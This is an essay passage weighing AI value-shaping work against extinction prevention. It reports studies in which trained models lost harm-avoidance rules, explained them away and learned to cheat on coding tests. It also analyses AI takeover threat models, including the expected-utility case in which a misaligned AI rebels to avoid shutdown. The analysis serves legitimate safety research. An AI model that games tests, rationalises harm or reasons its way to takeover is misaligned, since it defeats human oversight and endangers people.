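Project V can succeed only if developers can choose the values of AI systems, if those values last, and if people know which ones to choose. Current training partly meets the first condition. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained a small open model from OpenAI on a constitution with five rules. Three were to avoid harm, be honest and never game a test. The other two were to favour America and to prefer six particular cheeses, so that the experimenters could easily see whether the model had learned anything new. After training, the models almost always chose the listed cheese and the American company, which the original model rarely did.

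Judged only by the cheeses, the training would have looked like a complete success, but the more important rules were harder to teach. The trained models gave fewer harmful answers to requests disguised as maths problems, but they lied on factual questions about as often as before. In a test of misconduct by AI agents, two of the three trained versions took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original.

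### Whether trained values last

Khursheed and colleagues then trained the models in ways that rewarded breaking the rules. In one experiment, they rewarded helpful answers to harmful requests, but only when the requests looked like maths problems. The original model's rate of seriously harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps of training. The models with a constitution reached 60% in the same number of steps and had caught up by step 120. When they kept rewarding obedience to the constitution on some of the other prompts, the rate still reached 65%.

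The constitution also changed how the models reasoned about breaking it. Before 92% of their harmful answers, they argued that their rules didn't apply, for example because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". The original model did this before only 34% of its harmful answers. Some of the training survived a separate experiment that rewarded cheating on coding tasks. The models with a constitution learned to cheat at coding, but they still cheated less than the original on written tasks unlike those in the training.

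This was a deliberately hostile test on a small model, and companies don't set out to reward harmful answers, but ordinary training can erode values too. Several groups have tried midtraining, the method Li and colleagues used, in which a model is trained early on documents about its intended values. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes the evidence on midtraining's robustness as mixed. In one earlier study, the effects persisted through later reinforcement learning, but in another they tended to disappear when the model learned to reason at length.

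*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) gave two versions of a model further training unrelated to values. Both drifted back towards their original misconduct, although the one with midtraining took longer to do so. That result comes from a single run. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), training a model to be helpful pushed its scores for compassion towards animals below those of a model with no compassion training, but training it to code did not.

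The last result is the most worrying for value-shaping work, because companies will always train their models to be helpful. The result suggests that for a value to last, a company has to keep training for it, up to the final stage and again with each new model. Improving one model's character may therefore have little lasting effect, while changing the company's standards, or the law, could affect many models.

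### The case for lasting effects

A value that survives training may still be lost later. Most political and moral projects fade within decades, and it is natural to expect the same of efforts to shape AI. If so, extinction is unusual in being permanent.

In a Forethought essay, MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but eventually settles in one slot. Societies have kept changing because rulers die, children don't fully share their parents' values, inventions upset the balance of power, and rivals attack. Advanced AI might remove all four causes of change. People might live indefinitely, or design successors who share their values exactly. Inventions would stop upsetting the balance of power once nothing important was left to invent. A single power might have no rivals, and if star systems are easy to defend, whoever settles them first might keep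 them.

MacAskill's most detailed mechanism comes from work by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A dominant government could train an AI system to understand a constitution and want to enforce it, then put it in charge of the police and the army. The government could store copies of the system in many places so that no accident would destroy them all. Whenever later versions had learned so much that their goals might have drifted, the government could load the original and check them against it. MacAskill likens this to bringing back James Madison to rule on the American constitution.

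The government wouldn't need to achieve this all at once. If it could secure its rule for ten years, use those years to secure another twenty, and use those to secure forty, a brief advantage could become permanent. MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the future will be, mostly through changes other than extinction or AI takeover.

Michelle Hutchinson takes the other side in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (Hutchinson, 2026), the post to which MacAskill was replying. She observes that inventions have often undone earlier attempts to control events, and that advanced AI will bring new inventions unusually quickly, though she accepts that immortal dictators would make lasting control more likely. When a commenter suggested that the first settlers of other galaxies would fix the values there, she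 replied that faster probes might later overtake them. The economist Robin Hanson adds in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on Overcoming Bias, that even a power that ruled Earth for a very long time would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years. That counts against permanent control, but values that lasted a billion years would still be well worth influencing.

Preventing extinction may not have permanent effects either, since later risks could undo it. Another commenter pointed out that people who expect lasting safety usually rely on space settlement, because no single disaster could reach every settlement. The distances between settlements might also preserve the settlers' ideas and institutions. Hutchinson concedes that she may have been too quick to treat extinction as permanent and everything else as temporary.

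*Beyond Existential Risk* argues that people who think only extinction has lasting effects would have no long-term reason to work on AI alignment, because an AI system that killed everyone would probably build its own civilisation. They could still want to save the people alive now. But to have a long-term reason, they must expect an AI's bad values to last, much as advocates of value-shaping work do.

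### Knowing which values to choose

The techniques that could make good values last could also make bad ones last. MacAskill thinks that we should act as though we had almost no idea what the best futures look like, and that committing to one vision now would be a great mistake. He also worries about the power to design the next generation. If moral progress happens partly because young people don't inherit all their elders' views, parents who could choose their children's values might end it.

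With some projects, people don't have to choose. Governments could write treaties on AI and space that expire unless the parties renew them, or temporarily ban settling other star systems. Developers could train AI systems to help people examine moral questions instead of giving them fixed answers. These projects preserve the chance to correct mistakes, but they make it harder to ensure that good values last. A treaty may expire when a better one can't be negotiated, and an AI system that reconsiders its values may abandon good ones.

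The three conditions multiply, which can reduce k a great deal. Suppose project V would shift probability as easily as project S if everything went as planned, so that k would be 1. Suppose developers have a 50% chance of instilling the values they intend, and those values have a 10% chance of lasting. Suppose also that the values have a 60% chance of making the best future more likely and a 40% chance of making it less likely by the same amount, for a net effect of 20%. Then

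k = 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01.

This is below 1/80, so project S ranks first even on the linear view. If the chance of lasting were 30%, k would be 0.03 and project V would rank first on the linear view, but not on a view with a low ceiling. These probabilities are invented, but the example shows why a huge best future isn't enough by itself to rank project V first. MacAskill calls tractability the strongest argument against his position.

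### What each project moves

Most real projects shift more than one of the probabilities in the example.

| Project | Main effect | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing AI takeover | From extinction or a worthless future to a surviving one | Smaller if the AI's own civilisation would have had value |
| Giving AI systems good, reflective values | From the modest future to the best | May prevent takeovers, or make them less bad |
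| Preventing a small group from seizing power | From the modest future to the best | Makes cruel futures less likely |
| Settling the rights of digital minds | From vast suffering to a modest or better future | Could make deals with AI systems easier, or give them more power |

Preventing a seizure of power deserves more attention than its place in this list suggests. MacAskill expects people who become dictators to be unusually narcissistic or sadistic, so their rule is more likely to lead to the worst futures. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gives a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. That is not an estimate of permanent control, since authoritarian governments have often fallen.

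Projects to prevent coups may also reduce the risk of extinction, which would make them partly survival projects. One reader of Hutchinson's post suggested that a ruler who depended on AI to stay in power might hand over more and more control to it, making it easier for the AI to take over.

Survival and good values also interact. Survival work may save futures that go poorly, because worlds that need rescuing tend to be badly run. MacAskill sees no similar problem for value-shaping work, since there is little reason to think the worlds it improves are especially likely to perish. But value-shaping work helps only if humanity survives. If the risk of humanity not surviving rose from 20% to 50%, project V would lose three eighths of its expected value.

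One reason to prioritise survival is that work on values may be able to wait. If Christiano is right that much of the risk of extinction lies in the next three years, people who survive them could work on values afterwards. This argument fails if the same AI systems that create the risk also let someone lock in the world's values during those years.

### A change of priorities

Hutchinson wrote in May 2026 because people concerned with the far future seemed to be focusing less on extinction, and she had found few published reasons for the change. A decade earlier, they had mostly tried to prevent events that would kill everyone. By 2026, many worried more about a small group using AI to take control.

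She found some good reasons when she asked around. AI systems had turned out to understand human goals fairly well, which made an utterly alien AI less likely. AI was progressing too fast for governments to keep up, but slowly enough for ambitious people to make plans. The US government also seemed less willing to regulate AI or to respect limits on its own power. But she suspected social causes too, such as wanting allies who care little about the far future. She gave other risks somewhat more priority than before, but worried that she was just following the crowd.

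MacAskill answered that the change was partly a correction. He estimated that AI safety still received 10 to 100 times as much money and labour, adjusted for quality, as work on AI-enabled concentration of power. He had also asked people at a February meeting on existential risk where they would send a highly capable person who could work on anything. Concentrated human power ranked first of nine areas, misaligned AI second, AI character sixth, and the wellbeing and rights of AI seventh. Only 16 people replied, so the ranking is weak evidence.

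Later warnings from Hubinger and Christiano weaken Hutchinson's first reason. An AI system can understand what people want without caring about it. According to Axios, Hubinger said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. But higher risk doesn't mean that another researcher will reduce it by more, especially if many are already working on it.

### Gambling with other people's lives

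*Suicidal Compassion*, a September 2026 essay in AI Frontiers, makes the harsher accusation that many people at AI companies lean towards total utilitarianism and might risk human extinction for the chance of a universe full of blissful AI systems. In the essay's hypothetical example, the public votes to keep humans in charge of society. Utilitarians who saw this as disastrous lock-in might then release AI systems that shared their values and could take over.

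The essay is right about what the linear view implies. If the modest future is worth 0.0001 of the best future, someone who maximises expected value should give it up for any gamble with a better than 0.01% chance of the best future, even if the other outcome is extinction. The essay has less evidence that people at AI companies would act on this. It cites the researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals would accept extinction because AI would be morally superior, but this is one person's estimate. It also lists marriages and friendships between Anthropic's staff and leading effective altruists, which are weak evidence of what anyone would risk. The essay grants that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction.

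Some utilitarians have proposed a compromise. In the version Shulman and Bostrom describe, AI systems with a great capacity for happiness receive 99.99% of resources and humans receive the rest. Out of 20 billion galaxies, the human share would be two million, far more than the modest good future needs. AI Frontiers cites the split as proof of where utilitarian priorities lie, but the better objection is that humans might have no way to enforce the bargain once AI systems controlled everything else.

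MacAskill replies to this kind of criticism that caring about the far future doesn't commit anyone to maximising its value by every available means. People also have special obligations to those alive today, which he thinks generally favour survival work. Someone can believe that the best future is 10,000 times as good as the modest one and still think it wrong to stake other people's lives on reaching it.

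The essay ends with a principle of this sort, that a small group should not be allowed to gamble with the future of civilisation. The principle doesn't depend on whether value has a ceiling, and it doesn't apply only to utilitarians. A company that builds superintelligence for profit, while its own safety researchers put the risk of extinction above 10%, is also gambling with the lives of people who never agreed to the risk.

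The principle has less to do with the choice between projects S and V. A donor who pays for better AI values instead of takeover prevention leaves a risk as it was. She hasn't endangered anyone, any more than someone who gives to a museum instead of a hospital has. The principle would forbid a value-shaping project that made extinction more likely, such as releasing a powerful AI system in defiance of a public vote. It can't require everyone's consent to every risk, since almost any AI policy endangers somebody and future people can't be asked. A fair public decision is probably the closest substitute for their consent.

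The essay's own remedy is a value-shaping project. It proposes that AI systems follow common-sense morality, and suggests a theory called Eigenism, under which people should care more about those they are more closely connected to. This would protect humans from replacement, but developers would still have to instil it, make it last and be right about it. Digital minds could also fare badly if few people felt connected to them.

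### Should AI systems be averse to risk?

An AI system might face the same kind of gamble. Suppose a system has the wrong goals, and people offer it a millionth of all reachable resources if it cooperates. It could instead try to take everything, and would get nothing if it failed. If it values resources linearly, then by its own values it should attempt a takeover whenever the chance of success is better than one in a million.

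Now suppose its utility is x / (x + c), where c is a hundredth of what it has been offered. The offer has a utility of 0.99, so it should rebel only if its chance of success is above 99%. Risk aversion might therefore make even a misaligned system safe to bargain with, as MacAskill and Davidson suggest. The ceiling on utility has to apply to what the system itself receives. If it applied to the value of a universe full of other civilisations, the system would again choose almost as if its utility were linear.

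But a cautious system will choose whatever is safest for it, which might not be cooperation. If it assigns a 5% chance to people breaking their promise and shutting it down, cooperating is worth only about 0.94. It should then rebel if its chance of success is 95%. People might have almost no chance of winning against a superintelligence as powerful as the one Christiano describes, so caution would give the system a reason to take over. Risk aversion is therefore more useful in systems that could plausibly lose, and it works only if they can trust the people making the offer.

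An AI system that made decisions for humanity by maximising value on the linear view would take terrible risks with our survival. A low ceiling on utility would make it more careful, but if it assigned the modest future a utility of 0.8, it would still give up that future for an 85% chance of the best one and a 15% chance of extinction. Many people would want to be asked first, so developers could add a rule against staking human survival without public consent, whatever the expected utility. But the models in Khursheed and colleagues' experiment had a rule against causing harm, and after training that rewarded breaking it, they usually produced a reason why it didn't apply.
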